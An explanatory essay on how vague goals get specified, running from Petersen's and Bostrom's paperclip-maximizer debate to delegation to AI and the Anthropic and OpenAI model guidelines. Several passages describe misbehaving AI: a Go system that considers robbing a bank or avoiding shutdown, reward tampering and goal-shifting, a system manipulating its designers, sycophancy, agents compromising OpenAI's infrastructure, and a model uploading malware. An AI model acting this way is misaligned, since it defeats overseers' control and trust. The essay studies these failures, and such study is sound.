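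Millgram thinks specialists get round this by telling outsiders what they ought to do and leaving out most of the reasons. The owner of the roof learns that there is a good argument for replacing the tiles, without learning what it is. Similarly, a factory manager who reads "0.08 parts per million" knows which limit her state has to meet, but not that someone had to decide whether a temporary loss of lung capacity counts as harm.

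The owner of the roof can at least see next winter whether it leaks, but a citizen can't check the ozone limit this way, because extra asthma attacks would show up only in statistics that other specialists compile. If the EPA had specified "public health" badly, the people it was acting for might never find out.

Millgram may exaggerate how closed the specialisms are. Lumsden and Ulatowski stress that one person can belong to several at once, and such people can explain one field to people in another. The EPA has a scientific advisory committee, and the agency's opponents can hire their own scientists. The judges in the ozone case did not need to be toxicologists to ask how much harm was too much, because toxicology can't answer that question. Officials could ask the public in ordinary language how many extra hospital visits each summer would be acceptable. But they would first have to notice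 that choosing an averaging period or a definition of harm raises such a question, and people who have worked with their field's standards for years may no longer see it.

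## How could an AI system work out what a vague goal means?

The EPA had to decide what counted as harm before it could set an ozone limit. Similarly, an AI system told to make as many paperclips as possible would have to decide what counts as a paperclip. The example comes from Nick Bostrom, who imagined a company giving this goal to a superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than any human. In his story, the system turns everything it can reach into paperclips, including people, though it bears them no malice. *Superintelligence as superethical* (Petersen 2016) uses specificationism to argue that this outcome may be less likely than it seems, because a system clever enough to work out what "paperclip" means might also work out why people want paperclips.

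### What counts as a paperclip?

Petersen asks whether staples or C-clamps would count as paperclips. Would a clip count if it were 20 nanometres long and too small to hold paper, or if it existed only in a computer simulation? A paperclip maximizer needs the answers, because it will make whatever counts and is easiest to make. The most important question is whether something still counts as a paperclip when there is no paper left and nobody to use it. If something must have some chance of being useful to count as a paperclip, the maximizer is much less dangerous.

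Programmers could settle a few of these questions in advance, but many more would remain. They couldn't just show the system a sample and ask for more things like it, because they would also have to say whether "like it" meant the same shape, the same history or the same dust on the surface.

Petersen then argues in six steps. He thinks Bostrom already accepts the first five, and adds the last himself:

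1. Typical final goals (Bostrom's term for final ends) are underspecified, so a system can satisfy them in ways nobody intended.
2. A system therefore has to learn what such a goal is.
3. It learns this best by coherence reasoning, in which it adjusts its goals and beliefs to fit one another.
4. A coherent agent's goals have to fit those of its future selves.
5. For software, this includes every later system that carries on the same goals.
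6. The goals also have to fit the purposes of those who came before, including the system's designers, and through them the purposes of other people.

He concludes that the system would look for the most coherent way to combine everyone's goals, and he thinks this is plausibly the same thing as ethical reasoning.

Petersen grants that the third step alone would not make the system ethical, citing the coherent Caligula. He argues for the fourth step using the philosopher Sharon Street's character Hortense, who does not care about pain on future Tuesdays. Hortense books a painful operation for a Tuesday to save a little money on the anaesthetic. But she knows that when Tuesday comes she will be horrified and cancel, so she considers hiring thugs to drag her to the hospital. She seems more like two people in conflict than one person with an odd preference. Petersen takes this to show that a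 coherent agent must be able to count on its later selves to cooperate.

Software can copy itself and exchange memories, so it may be unclear whether a later system is the same agent or a new one. Bostrom suggests that we could sometimes identify such agents by the goals they carry on, which he calls "teleological threads". Petersen extends these threads back to the system's designers, who directed it towards their goals as it directs its successors towards its own. On Petersen's account, the system can guess why its designers wanted paperclips, and so it settles on making useful ones. Petersen adds that even if the designer was a mad scientist taking revenge on an old boss, the system would find no sharp line between her goals and other people's.

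### Do the designers' purposes bind the system?

The last step is the weakest. A system has a reason to give its successors its own goals, because they can act on those goals later, but it has no similar reason to adopt its predecessors' goals. Similarly, a woman may know that her parents had her so that somebody would take over the farm, and still decide to become a dentist.

Petersen himself makes a similar point about evolution in his later paper *Machines learning values*. Natural selection got people to reproduce by making things like food and sex rewarding, but he doesn't think it follows that reproduction is our one true final goal. He could reply that evolution has no purposes for us to inherit, but the parents on the farm do have purposes, and their daughter still isn't incoherent.

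The step is more convincing if the system is trying to find out what its designers meant. An architect who doesn't understand "comfortable" in her brief has good reason to ask why the couple want the house, because their purposes are evidence of what the brief means. But she need not ask the neighbours about their goals. The system would need some reason to care about people other than its designers before it took everyone's goals into account, and Petersen's claim that the lines between agents are blurred doesn't clearly supply one.

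Petersen put the chance that superintelligences would automatically be ethical at about 30%. He points out that all his claims together are much less plausible than each one alone. If the six steps were independent and each had an 82% chance of being right, the chance of all six being right would be 0.82<sup>6</sup>, or about 30%, though he does not say he reached his figure this way.

Petersen also makes an exception for simple, precise goals. Engineers might specify a paperclip's alloy, shape and size so exactly that the system had nothing left to work out, and so no need to ask what paperclips were for. Petersen is inclined to doubt that a superintelligence could have so simple a goal, because the possible means to a goal may supply part of its content. This idea is close to John Dewey's. But if a superintelligence could have such a goal, Petersen says, "we would still be in serious trouble".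 By 2020 he was calling the whole argument the best comfort he could come up with, though "pretty cold" comfort.

### Any intelligence with any goal?

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) makes the main opposing case. His orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal. By intelligence he means roughly skill at prediction, planning and means–end reasoning. He says "almost" because there are exceptions. For example, a very simple system may not have enough memory for a complicated goal, and an intelligent system that urgently wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long.

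The thesis resembles Hume's view of reason, but Bostrom does not need Hume to be right. Even if some moral beliefs could motivate an agent by themselves, a highly intelligent system might never acquire them, or might have stronger desires that overrode them. Bostrom can also grant that indifference to future Tuesdays is irrational, since someone who has it may still plan very well.

Petersen replies that this last move assumes a sharp distinction between instrumental and final goals. If specificationists are right, there is no sharp boundary between working out what one's final goal is and finding constitutive means to a vaguer goal. It would then be hard to imagine an agent that was good at finding such means but hopeless at working out its final goal.

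But the thesis seems to need only some clear cases, not a sharp line. The exactly specified paperclip is one, because a system could aim to make as many of these clips as possible and be very good at finding ways to do it. A vague goal doesn't refute the thesis either. "Paperclip" can be read in many ways, including one that counts tiny, useless clips, and Bostrom can say that a system of any intelligence could adopt any of these readings as its goal.

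The blurred line between ends and means undermines the quick inference from the instruction "maximize paperclips" to human extinction, because that inference assumes one reading of the instruction. If a system has to choose a reading, the goal it ends up with may depend partly on how well it reasons. This is compatible with Bostrom's thesis, which is about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, not how likely they are. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* argues that people move from the claim about possibility to one about likelihood, and so exaggerate the chance of hostile AI. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) draws the more modest lesson that making a system very good at means–end reasoning doesn't guarantee that it will care about human welfare or anything else in particular.

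Recent critics of the thesis often confuse what is possible with what is likely. *SciFi-Benchmark* (2025) reports that its tests of AI systems seem to challenge the thesis, because systems approaching general intelligence acquire common sense, which makes the paperclip story unlikely. But developers trained these systems in particular ways, largely on human writing, so good results can show what such training tends to produce, not what every intelligent system must be like. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that intelligence evolved to help organisms survive, so what they learn depends on what they need. This may show that evolved intelligence always comes with some values, but those values need not be good for others.

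### The Go player that could rob a bank

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, argue that the usual case for catastrophic AI relies on two meanings of "intelligence". One premise is that a superintelligent system could escape human control, which requires general intelligence like ours, only more of it. The other is the orthogonality thesis, which they accept only for instrumental intelligence, the ability to reach a given goal. If "intelligence" means different things in the two premises, the conclusion doesn't follow.

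Müller and Cannon ask us to imagine a system built to win at Go. To be dangerous, it has to think beyond the board. It might realise that it could bribe its opponent with money from a bank robbery, or that it can't win if someone turns it off. They ask why its thinking should stop there. An adult playing against a child may realise that the point is for both to enjoy themselves, and let the child win. If the Go system can think this broadly about its situation, it seems arbitrary to suppose that it could never think "some things are more important than me winning at Go".

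In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, Häggström (2021) replies that a superintelligent system could certainly consider this thought but would probably not accept it. If "more important" means "leads to more wins", the thought is false, and intelligent systems avoid false beliefs. If it instead means something independent of the system's goal, such as "leads to fewer violations of the Ten Commandments", the system can see that the thought is true and not care.

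Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, gives a similar account of a paperclip maximizer that wonders whether it should preserve ecosystems instead. It needs a standard to compare the two goals, and the only one it has is the number of paperclips. It will usually get more paperclips by keeping its goal, but there are exceptions. For example, a more powerful system might threaten to destroy every paperclip it could find unless the maximizer changed its goal, and promise 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips if it did. The maximizer would then agree, because changing its goal would lead to more paperclips.

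He admits that this reasoning would fail if there were objective moral truths that any sufficiently intelligent agent could discover and would then have to act on. His claim that a real paperclip maximizer would never reform would then be partly circular, because it assumes that such fixed goals are possible. He doubts that all these conditions hold. Dung (2024), in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, likewise rejects arguments that a superintelligence must be moral, whether they rest on moral realism or on links between intelligence and moral reasoning.

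Häggström has the stronger argument about Go. As Williams argued, when people reflect on their goals, they start from something they already care about. The Go system has only the goal of winning to start from, and the rules of Go define exactly what counts as a win.

The paperclip case is different because the goal isn't definite. Häggström suggests that people change their goals partly because they are confused about what those goals are, whereas his maximizer knows exactly what its goal is. But suppose the maximizer still has to decide whether useless clips count. It can't settle this by asking which answer leads to more paperclips, because that depends on what counts as a paperclip. If useless clips count, it will get more by counting them, and if they don't, it will get more by excluding them and making usable ones. Häggström's argument explains why a system would protect a definite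 goal, but not how it would make a vague one definite.

He does describe a possibility that fits vague goals better, following a suggestion by Stuart Armstrong. A system's goal might change as the system reflected, and eventually stop changing. The orthogonality thesis suggests that the final goal could be almost anything, while a strong form of moral realism suggests that it would always be the same. There might instead be a limited number of final goals that reflection could lead to. Designers would then have to find a good one and start the system with a goal close enough to it.

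### Averaging over the readings

A system can act while it is still uncertain which reading of a goal is right. Bostrom favours a method, adapted from a proposal by the AI researcher Daniel Dewey, in which the system considers many candidate goals, each expressed as a "utility function" that scores every possible outcome. The system estimates how likely each candidate is to be the right one, then chooses the plan with the highest average score, weighted by those probabilities.

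Suppose the system assigns a probability of 0.6 to "paperclip" meaning anything shaped like one, and 0.4 to it meaning only usable clips. Plan X makes a huge number of tiny clips, and plan Y makes ordinary ones.

| | Any clip shape counts (0.6) | Only usable clips count (0.4) | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan X | 10 | 0 | 6.0 |
| Plan Y | 6 | 7 | 6.4 |

The system chooses Y, although X is better on the more probable reading. Because it averages over the readings, it is cautious about a plan that would be worthless if it had misunderstood the goal. It would choose X only if it assigned a probability of more than about 64% to the reading on which any clip shape counts.

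The system also has a reason to find out which reading is right. If it could learn this before acting, it would have a 0.6 chance of choosing X and scoring 10 and a 0.4 chance of choosing Y and scoring 7. Its average score would be 8.8, which is 2.4 points more than it would expect without the information. Bostrom imagines a system whose goal is to realise whatever values he has described in a sealed envelope. As Petersen explains, it would have little incentive to hurt anybody while finding out what the envelope says, because it would think that doing so probably violated his instructions.

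This caution depends on the scores being comparable. If the system counted the tiny clips one by one, X might score 1,000 on the first reading instead of 10. X would then beat Y by 10.0 to 6.99 even if that reading had only a 1% chance of being right. Somebody has to decide how many tiny clips on one reading are worth a usable clip on the other, which is the same kind of decision as the Raiffas' choice of weights.

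In Bostrom's scheme, the probabilities come from a "value criterion", a description of what makes a candidate goal the right one. Petersen's example is "do what humans would find most rewarding". The system would have to infer what that is from what people do and say. He admits that much of the problem recurs in specifying the criterion. Behaviour also gives only incomplete evidence of what people intend or value, as *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) notes. Someone who pays for a gym and never goes might value exercise or might just have forgotten to cancel.

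### Moving the target

Any system that can adjust its own goals is in danger of what Petersen calls thinkful wishing, which is what the fox did when he decided he had never wanted the grapes. Suppose the paperclip system can change its weights from 0.6 and 0.4 to 0.9 and 0.1. Plan X now has an expected score of 9.0 and plan Y has 6.1, so the system switches from Y to X. Its expected score rises from 6.4 to 9.0, but only because it has changed what counts as success. By its original weights, it has given up a plan that scores 6.4 for one that scores 6.0.

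A system can also cheat by changing its evidence. If it gets a reward whenever its camera shows a large pile of paperclips, it could tape a photograph of such a pile in front of the lens. Petersen compares this to wishful thinking, because the system has a false belief about how many clips there are. The thinkful wisher may count its clips correctly but be wrong about which ones matter.

A weight of 0.9 on the first reading could be right, for instance if the designers explained that they make furniture for dolls' houses. What matters is how the system arrived at the number. Before it asks a question, the average of the weights it might have afterwards should equal the weight it has now. So if one answer could raise the weight to 0.9, another must be able to lower it. If the inquiry is certain to end at 0.9, the system isn't learning anything from it. Suppose instead that the system has an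 even chance of ending at 0.9 or at 0.3, which average 0.6. At 0.9 it would choose X and expect 9.0, and at 0.3 it would choose Y and expect 6.7. Before asking, it can therefore expect 7.85, which is better than 6.4 but not as good as the 9.0 it could get by cheating.

Designers could make the system judge any change to its weights by its current weights. It would then avoid tampering with them, since the result would be plan X, worth only 6.0. But it might still influence the people it was learning from. In Bostrom's scheme, the probability of each reading depends on the state of the world, which the system can alter. For example, it could persuade its designers to say that they love tiny clips. Their new opinion would be bad evidence if the criterion is what they meant when they built the system, but it would make the first reading correct if the criterion is whatever they approve of in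 the end.

Petersen reports that Tom Everitt and Marcus Hutter found a related problem in their own value-learning system, which had an incentive to "optimise its evidence" in favour of goals that were easier to satisfy. They proposed a fix but worried that it might not work in general.

### Is there anything in the envelope?

Bostrom accepts that such a system keeps the same final goal throughout. Learning, in a phrase Petersen quotes, "changes only the AI's beliefs about the goal". This is clearly right in the envelope case, since the words on the paper stay the same while the system guesses at them. Fehige said much the same about the politician who discovers that he cared about homeless people all along. But Bostrom thinks some human changes do alter the goal itself. For example, someone who decides to have a child may expect to come to value the child for its own sake.

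Petersen is willing to call both kinds of change learning, as long as the agent is making a vague goal more precise. The difference matters if the designers never thought about 20-nanometre clips. The envelope then contains only the word "paperclips", and there may be no fact that the 0.6 probability is about. Bostrom could supply one by asking what the designers would have said if someone had raised the question. But their answer might depend on how that person worded it, just as the couple's choice of kitchen might depend on which drawing they saw first. A system that chose the wording could then get the answer it preferred without lying.

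In the 2020 paper, Petersen proposes starting with many simple goals in the hope that they will combine into the complex one the designers want. Suppose the designers want a system to promote human happiness. If they reward it only for smiles, it might fill the universe with tiny smiling faces. They could also reward it for laughter, what people say about their lives, contented sighs, certain brain scans and the absence of coercion. The system would have to balance these signals, and in trying to do so it might hit on the idea that one thing, happiness, lies behind most of them.

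He illustrates the idea with a frog that snaps at any small dark object. We can't tell whether the frog is after flies or dark spots. If it also used smell and body heat, and left for another pond when someone kept throwing it metal pellets, we could more plausibly say it was after flies.

This could help to rule out crude mistakes. It is less likely to settle what happiness is, because the signals will conflict in exactly the cases that people find difficult, such as a man who smiles and laughs but says his life is going badly. Petersen also identifies what he calls the recipe problem. Engineers usually get a complicated mixture right by trial and error, but with a superintelligence they might not get the chance to correct their first error.

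### What language models do with a vague request

Language models learn first from huge amounts of text and then, usually, from feedback. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare or rate a model's answers, and training makes the kinds of answers they prefer more likely. In Constitutional AI, another model evaluates the answers against a list of written principles. Neither Bostrom's account nor Petersen's describes this training very well.

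Bostrom's value learner has a list of candidate goals with a probability for each, but training on feedback doesn't require such a list. Bostrom says that in ordinary reinforcement learning the reward stays fixed and the system only gets better at estimating what leads to it. This fits the training of language models quite well, with good ratings as the reward. After training, however, the model usually gets no rating while it is answering a question, and it acts on the tendencies it acquired in training. We could describe those tendencies as weights on different readings of a request, just as an observer could work out numbers for the walker at the ditch, but that wouldn't show that the model uses such weights when it answers.

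Petersen's account fits better once someone is using the model. Suppose a plumber asks for a short, friendly reminder to a customer who hasn't paid. The model has to decide how short and friendly to make it, and it can draw on a great deal of writing about what people want from such letters. It is unlikely to maximise shortness and friendliness by sending only a smiling face. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) appeals to this kind of ability to argue against stories about literal-minded superintelligences. It cites Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini, who argue that language models understand morality well and are therefore much less prone to exploit badly stated goals.

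But a model can understand what someone wants without being disposed to provide it. *Architectural Wisdom* (2026), which defends the orthogonality thesis, points out that language models have become far more capable in three years and are still sycophantic (they tend to tell people what they want to hear). If a novelist asks for honest criticism and the model praises a dull book, the model may still be able to explain what honest criticism would be. The raters may have liked praise, in which case training replaced a demanding standard with an easier one. The result resembles thinkful wishing, although the model did not change its own standard to score better.

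A language model also has several sets of designers, in Petersen's broad sense. Fourie (2025), in *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals*, argues that people impose ends on AI systems through design, training and deployment, and that ends imposed at different levels can conflict. The company that trained the model may want it to be honest, a shop that uses it may want to sell sofas, and a customer may want to know whether a sofa will last. Petersen's system is supposed to look for the most coherent combination of these purposes. Training a model on ratings doesn't guarantee that it will do this, or even that it will interpret the same instruction the same way in two conversations.

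Some developers write the purposes down. In *Reasoning over Boundaries* (2025), language models deliberate about written "specifications" while they work on a task. In AI research, a specification is usually a list of requirements, whereas for Richardson it is a step in reasoning. These lists cover both users' preferences and risks to avoid, and according to the paper, doing better on one can mean doing worse on the other. A model that reconciles the two is doing something like what Richardson described, though other people supplied its norms and it may have no say in changing them.

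*The Specification Trap* (2025) objects to this last feature, arguing that feedback training and Constitutional AI are useful safety measures for tools but can't align autonomous systems, because the specifications they use are closed. John Dewey similarly criticized teachers whose aims could not change in response to what they learned about the children. But opening the specification makes thinkful wishing possible. If a system may revise what "paperclip" means when it learns something new, its designers need to be able to tell whether it has learned what people want or only what is easy to make.

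## Who should decide what an abstract goal means when an AI system acts on it?

Suppose a city council has 100 bus-hours a week to share between two districts and tells an AI system to divide them "fairly". (A bus-hour is one bus running for one hour.) District A has 10,000 riders and 3,000 residents without a car. District B has 2,000 riders and 1,500 residents without a car. Before the system can do any arithmetic, it has to decide what fairness requires here. It could use any of these rules:

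| Rule | Hours for A | Hours for B | Hours per 1,000 riders (A, B) | Hours per 1,000 residents without a car (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal hours per rider | 83 | 17 | 8.3, 8.3 | 27.8, 11.1 |
| Equal hours per district | 50 | 50 | 5.0, 25.0 | 16.7, 33.3 |
| In proportion to residents without a car | 67 | 33 | 6.7, 16.7 | 22.2, 22.2 |

Each rule makes one thing equal and leaves another unequal. If each district gets 50 hours, for example, a rider in B gets five times as much service as a rider in A. Sensible people could call any of the three divisions fair. The council hasn't chosen between them, so when the system picks one, it decides what the council's goal means, even if it reports only a calculation.

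The choice also affects the facts that later choices depend on. District B may have few riders because it has few buses. If the system gives B 17 hours and 500 riders there stop using the service, the same rule will give B only 13 hours next time (100 × 1,500 ÷ 11,500). Anyone who looked only at ridership would think B needed even less than before.

The system can look for evidence of what the council meant. If councillors approved the money after complaints that people in B couldn't get to hospital, the rule about residents without a car is a better guess than the rule about riders. But half the councillors may have wanted to relieve crowded buses in A and the other half to help people without cars. In that case, they agreed on the word "fairly" but not on a purpose, and the system would be taking sides by choosing either rule.

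### Working it out and having the final say

Someone might accept what Dewey and the specificationists say about deliberation, and conclude that the council can't keep control of the end:

1. Nobody can fully separate deliberation about a vague end from deliberation about the means to it.
2. The system deliberates about the means.
3. So the system also deliberates about the end.
4. So the system shares authority over the end.

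The third step is reasonable in the bus case. The fourth doesn't follow, because working out an answer doesn't give anyone the right to impose it. A judge's clerk may research a case, identify the deciding issue and draft the whole opinion, but there is no judgment until the judge signs it. The council can likewise leave nearly all the thinking to the system and still reject its proposal. To keep authority over the end, the council needs the right to approve, amend or revoke a specification, but it doesn't need to have come up with the specification itself.

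In *Aligned with Whom?*, Korinek and Balwit (2022) describe delegation in three steps: the principal identifies her goals, she conveys them to the delegate, and the delegate translates them into actions. They say that in practice these steps "cannot be cleanly separated from each other", but they still treat whose goals the delegate should serve as a separate question. They also point out that a delegate needs discretion to be useful, since the principal wants to benefit from its better knowledge or spare time, and that this discretion causes problems when the delegate's aims differ from hers.

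Dewey's account suggests a better objection to leaving the thinking to the system, which is that a principal who hasn't worked through the means is poorly placed to judge the end. In Dewey's example, a man buying a suit couldn't tell how much style mattered to him until he compared actual suits. A councillor who receives two numbers and a paragraph of reasons hasn't made that kind of comparison. She can still refuse the proposal, but she doesn't know when she should, and may approve it because it looks competent.

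In the bus example, such an approval might cover very little. Suppose the council approves 67 and 33, believing it has put people without cars first. Averaging the results of the other two rules gives the same figures, because 66⅔ is halfway between 50 and 83⅓. If 500 more people in B then get rid of their cars and start cycling, the rule about residents without a car gives 60 and 40, while the average still gives 67 and 33. A council that approved only the numbers hasn't decided which to use. It needs to approve the rule, and to do that it has to see how the rules' results can differ.

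The system may have to plan routes, timetables and drivers' shifts, but a councillor can understand the three rules in a few minutes. So the principal only has to repeat the part of the deliberation where different readings of the end lead to different results.

However, somebody has to find that part, and if the system draws up the table, it also chooses the rows. It might leave out a fourth rule, such as making it equally easy for people in each district to reach a job within 45 minutes, and the council might never think of it. A principal can lose control of an end this way even if she has the last word on every proposal she sees.

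People other than the council also have something at stake. Korinek and Balwit call a system "directly aligned" if it pursues goals consistent with its operator's, and "socially aligned" if it takes into account everyone it affects. In one of their examples, a man named Mark builds a system to keep people engaged on a social network, and carries on after finding that it is making politics more polarised. The system does what he wants but harms other people. Similarly, a transport department that cared only about full buses could have a system that did what the department wanted and left much of district B stranded.

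Korinek and Balwit think that perfect social alignment is unattainable but that society can agree on a partial ranking of outcomes. Residents of both districts would probably agree that giving A all 100 hours is unfair, even if they couldn't agree whether it should get 50 or 67. The system can follow this agreement, but where residents disagree, councillors whom they can vote out have a claim to settle the question, and the system doesn't gain that claim by guessing well.

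### OpenAI's research priorities

OpenAI says it already divides its own research this way. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) announces an automated "research intern" that people direct and give well-defined pieces of research, some of which would take a skilled researcher days. According to OpenAI, "people still set our research priorities" and also choose which findings to follow up and when to expand, halt or release a system.

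This is believable as a claim about authority. In July 2026, OpenAI discovered that its agents (AI systems that can take actions such as running code) had compromised its research infrastructure. It shut down a service it used for training, restored it with more restrictions, and paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. People could do this without following the agents' reasoning, just as the council could cancel a timetable it didn't understand. But they used their right to stop the agents only after the agents had done the damage.

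The evidence about who deliberates is weaker. OpenAI sorted its agents' output by type of work, from deciding what to work on to communicating the findings, and found that high-level planning was still a minimal fraction of it. But the amount of text is a poor measure of deliberation. "Count residents without a car" is five words long, while the timetable that depends on it might take thousands of lines. By this measure, nearly all of the system's work on the buses would look routine.

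Agents can also make choices about ends while doing other types of work. Suppose a researcher asks an agent to find out whether a change in training makes a model "reason better". The agent may have to choose the test problems and decide whether a right answer with a muddled explanation counts. These choices would look like design or analysis, but the agent would be deciding part of what "reason better" means, even though the researcher set the priority.

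OpenAI reports that over the previous six months, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours, and not at all in the rest. It doesn't say how often they changed the agent's goal and how often they fixed its code. These are the company's own measurements, and it calls them preliminary. Its definition of an intern also makes the claim of separation easier to satisfy, because someone has already resolved the vagueness in any task that really is well-defined.

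### Four ways to share the decision

The council could try to specify everything in advance. Under a complete rule, people know what to expect and can easily tell when the system has broken it. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution*, in which the AI company describes how it wants its Claude models to behave, adds that clear rules make a model harder to manipulate and don't depend on its good sense. But the council would have to do most of the thinking before it saw any results, and foresee awkward cases such as a teenager whose parents have a car, or a closed bridge that doubles every journey in B. Even if the rule had no gaps, the councillors might dislike the timetable it produced, since people often change their criteria while grading results.

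Anthropic thinks rules make the most sense when errors would be very harmful, when individual judgment may not be robust enough, or when a lack of firm commitments would invite manipulation. The council might therefore set one firm rule, that every district must keep a bus to the hospital, and leave other things open.

In a second arrangement, the system asks the council to approve each important specification. This gives the council closer control over the end, but it takes up the council's time and delays the work whenever the council is slow to answer. People who have to approve many requests may also stop reading them.

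Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) has some evidence about this from Claude Code, the company's agent for programmers. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without approving each action in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions this had risen to over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns (stretches of work between Claude starting and stopping), compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic concludes that experienced users still supervised Claude, but by watching for trouble instead of checking every step.

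This is a sensible way to supervise a program that crashes when something is wrong. It works less well for ends, because a badly specified end may cause no visible trouble. Buses can run on time all year on the 83 and 17 timetable, and no one would find anything wrong with it unless they asked whether the division was fair.

Somebody also has to decide which specifications are important enough to need approval. Suppose it costs the council £300 in staff time to answer a question and £40,000 to replace a published timetable. If the system estimates a 5% chance that it has misread "fairly", publishing without asking has an expected cost of 0.05 × £40,000 = £2,000, so it should ask. If it is only preparing a draft that would cost £500 to redo, the expected cost is £25, so it should carry on. But this calculation relies on the system's own estimate of the chance that it has misread the goal.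 If it wrongly puts that chance near zero, it won't ask, and the council won't know there was anything to approve.

Under a third arrangement, the council writes a standing account of its ends and gives the system discretion within it, much as Congress did with the EPA. The council might write that people with no other way to travel come first, that every district should have some evening service, and that crowding matters less than long waits. Such an account takes less time to write than a full specification and guides the system in cases nobody foresaw.

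A system can still misapply a perfectly clear account of its ends. Harvard Gazette's *One effort to safeguard humanity* (2026) reports that Mythos 5, an advanced Claude model, wrongly convinced itself that it was working in a simulated internet. It uploaded malware to a real public software library to complete a task, arguably breaking one of the constitution's absolute prohibitions. Neerav Kingsland, of Anthropic's in-house think tank, admitted that he would not say Claude follows the constitution 100% of the time. The failure seems to have come from a false belief about the situation, so a fuller account of Anthropic's ends might not have prevented it.

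The people affected may also have no say in the account. According to Harvard Gazette, the law professor Jonathan Zittrain, who reviewed the constitution before its publication, noted Anthropic's open acceptance that the document does not flow "from the governed". *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, by the blogger thezvi, begins with the question of how and when the constitution will be amended. A council's account would be better in this respect if residents could speak on it and vote out the councillors who wrote it, and Richardson would want residents to help write it.

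The last arrangement is to adopt a provisional goal and set a time to revise it. The council could choose 67 and 33 for six months, then look at waiting times, missed appointments and journeys people had given up making. This is closest to Dewey's view that the results test the end as well as the plan. It also lets the council learn things it couldn't have learned from a table.

But people rely on a timetable. A woman who takes a job because there is a bus at 6.40 can't easily revise her decision six months later, and if she expects the timetable to change, she may not take the job. The review can also go wrong if the system chooses the goal, collects the evidence and proposes the revision, since the system could then drift towards whatever is easiest to achieve, as in thinkful wishing. The council can make this drift less likely by choosing the measures before the six months begin and asking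 someone else to collect some of the data.

The council can combine these arrangements. It could fix the hospital rule in advance, approve the main rule for dividing the hours, write a short account to cover smaller matters, and review all of it after six months. The council should make more of the decision itself the more harm a wrong reading would do and the longer it would go unnoticed.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their models

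Anthropic and OpenAI both rely heavily on standing accounts of how their models should interpret requests. In its constitution, published on 21 January 2026, Anthropic says it generally prefers good judgment to strict rules. It asks Claude to look for several things behind a request, including the user's "immediate desires", which are the specific outcomes she wants from the exchange. Claude should interpret these neither too literally nor too liberally. Someone who asks for "a word that means happy" may want several to choose from, but someone who asks for help with an essay's flow probably doesn't want its content changed.

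The user's "final goals" are the deeper motives behind the request. A programmer who wants one bug fixed probably wants the whole program to work, so Claude should point out other bugs it notices, but not necessarily fix them. Such goals are not always what philosophers call final ends, since few people want working code for its own sake. "Background desiderata" are standards the user might not think to mention, such as staying in the same programming language.

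In the bus request, the immediate desire is to divide the hours. The final goal may be that people can get to work and to the doctor, and a background standard may be that no neighbourhood loses its only bus. Identifying these would help the system understand the request, but they don't determine how many hours B should get.

Anthropic also tells Claude not to assume too much about what a user "really" wants, and to ask "in cases of genuine ambiguity". The word "fairly" seems genuinely ambiguous here, because the results of the three rules differ by up to 33 hours and the request gives no reason to prefer one. But Claude has to judge whether the ambiguity is genuine, and a model that had mostly learned to treat fairness as equality per person might not detect it.

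Under the constitution, Claude takes instructions from its principals, who are Anthropic, the businesses that build products with it and the users. It should also consider the interests of people who don't give it instructions. If the council uses Claude, these people include the residents of B, and any power they have over the bus timetable comes through the council.

OpenAI's equivalent document is the Model Spec, which it reorganised on 29 October 2026 around five values, beginning with faithfulness to human intent. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports an example in which someone wants to compare job offers. The model may use a priority she mentioned earlier, such as predictable hours, as long as it shows her the assumption and lets her correct it.

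This would work well for a draft timetable. The system could write, "I have assumed that residents without a car matter most", and show what would change if they didn't. Stating the assumption takes less of the council's time than asking a question, because the council need only reply if it disagrees. But the system shouldn't take silence as approval, since the councillors may not have read the note.

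Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* gives examples of when the model should ask the user. Before booking a business trip to London, it should propose limits, such as a $4,000 budget and a 24-hour deadline. It must not exceed them, even if that would serve the user's interests. In another example, a user has told it to stop him ordering sweets on impulse. If he later wants a chocolate fondant, the model should ask once and then order it if he confirms. If he wants cupcakes for his child's class, it shouldn't ask, presumably because the instruction wasn't meant to cover them.

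In the example of the sweets, the model has to understand why the man gave the instruction, and if it went by the wording alone, it might well get the cupcakes wrong. But even when it has probably understood him, it leaves the decision about the fondant to him. OpenAI doesn't want the model to treat its prediction of what a user wants as a decision the user has made. The distinction between deliberation and authority therefore applies even here, where the deliberation might take only a second.

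According to thezvi, in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, under the new version the model should also cover all the possibilities when a request is ambiguous, if it can. It should ask for clarification as needed, and check with people when they might not endorse their own request on reflection. It could draft three timetables for the buses, but they can only run on one. Thezvi regrets that OpenAI made the control of side effects a "user-level" principle, which users can explicitly override, although he thinks the document is much the same overall.

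OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, which explains an earlier version of the Spec, divides authority at a more general level. It says that benefiting humanity is OpenAI's goal and "not a goal we want our models to pursue autonomously", because OpenAI would otherwise be judging, on society's behalf, which instructions deserved to be followed. It adds that OpenAI's statement of its goals still matters when there is ambiguity. The model may thus use a goal it has no authority to pursue on its own as evidence of what its instructions mean, as Petersen's paperclip system used its designers' purposes.

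The documents show what the companies are aiming for, which may differ from what their models do. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that OpenAI admits its current models do not yet fully reflect the new version of its guidelines, and Anthropic admits something similar about Claude.

### Do systems ask when a goal is open?

Anthropic's study of Claude Code also found that, in a sample of 500,000 sessions, Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. As tasks became more complex, its questions increased faster than people's interruptions. One would hope to see this if complex tasks leave more undecided.

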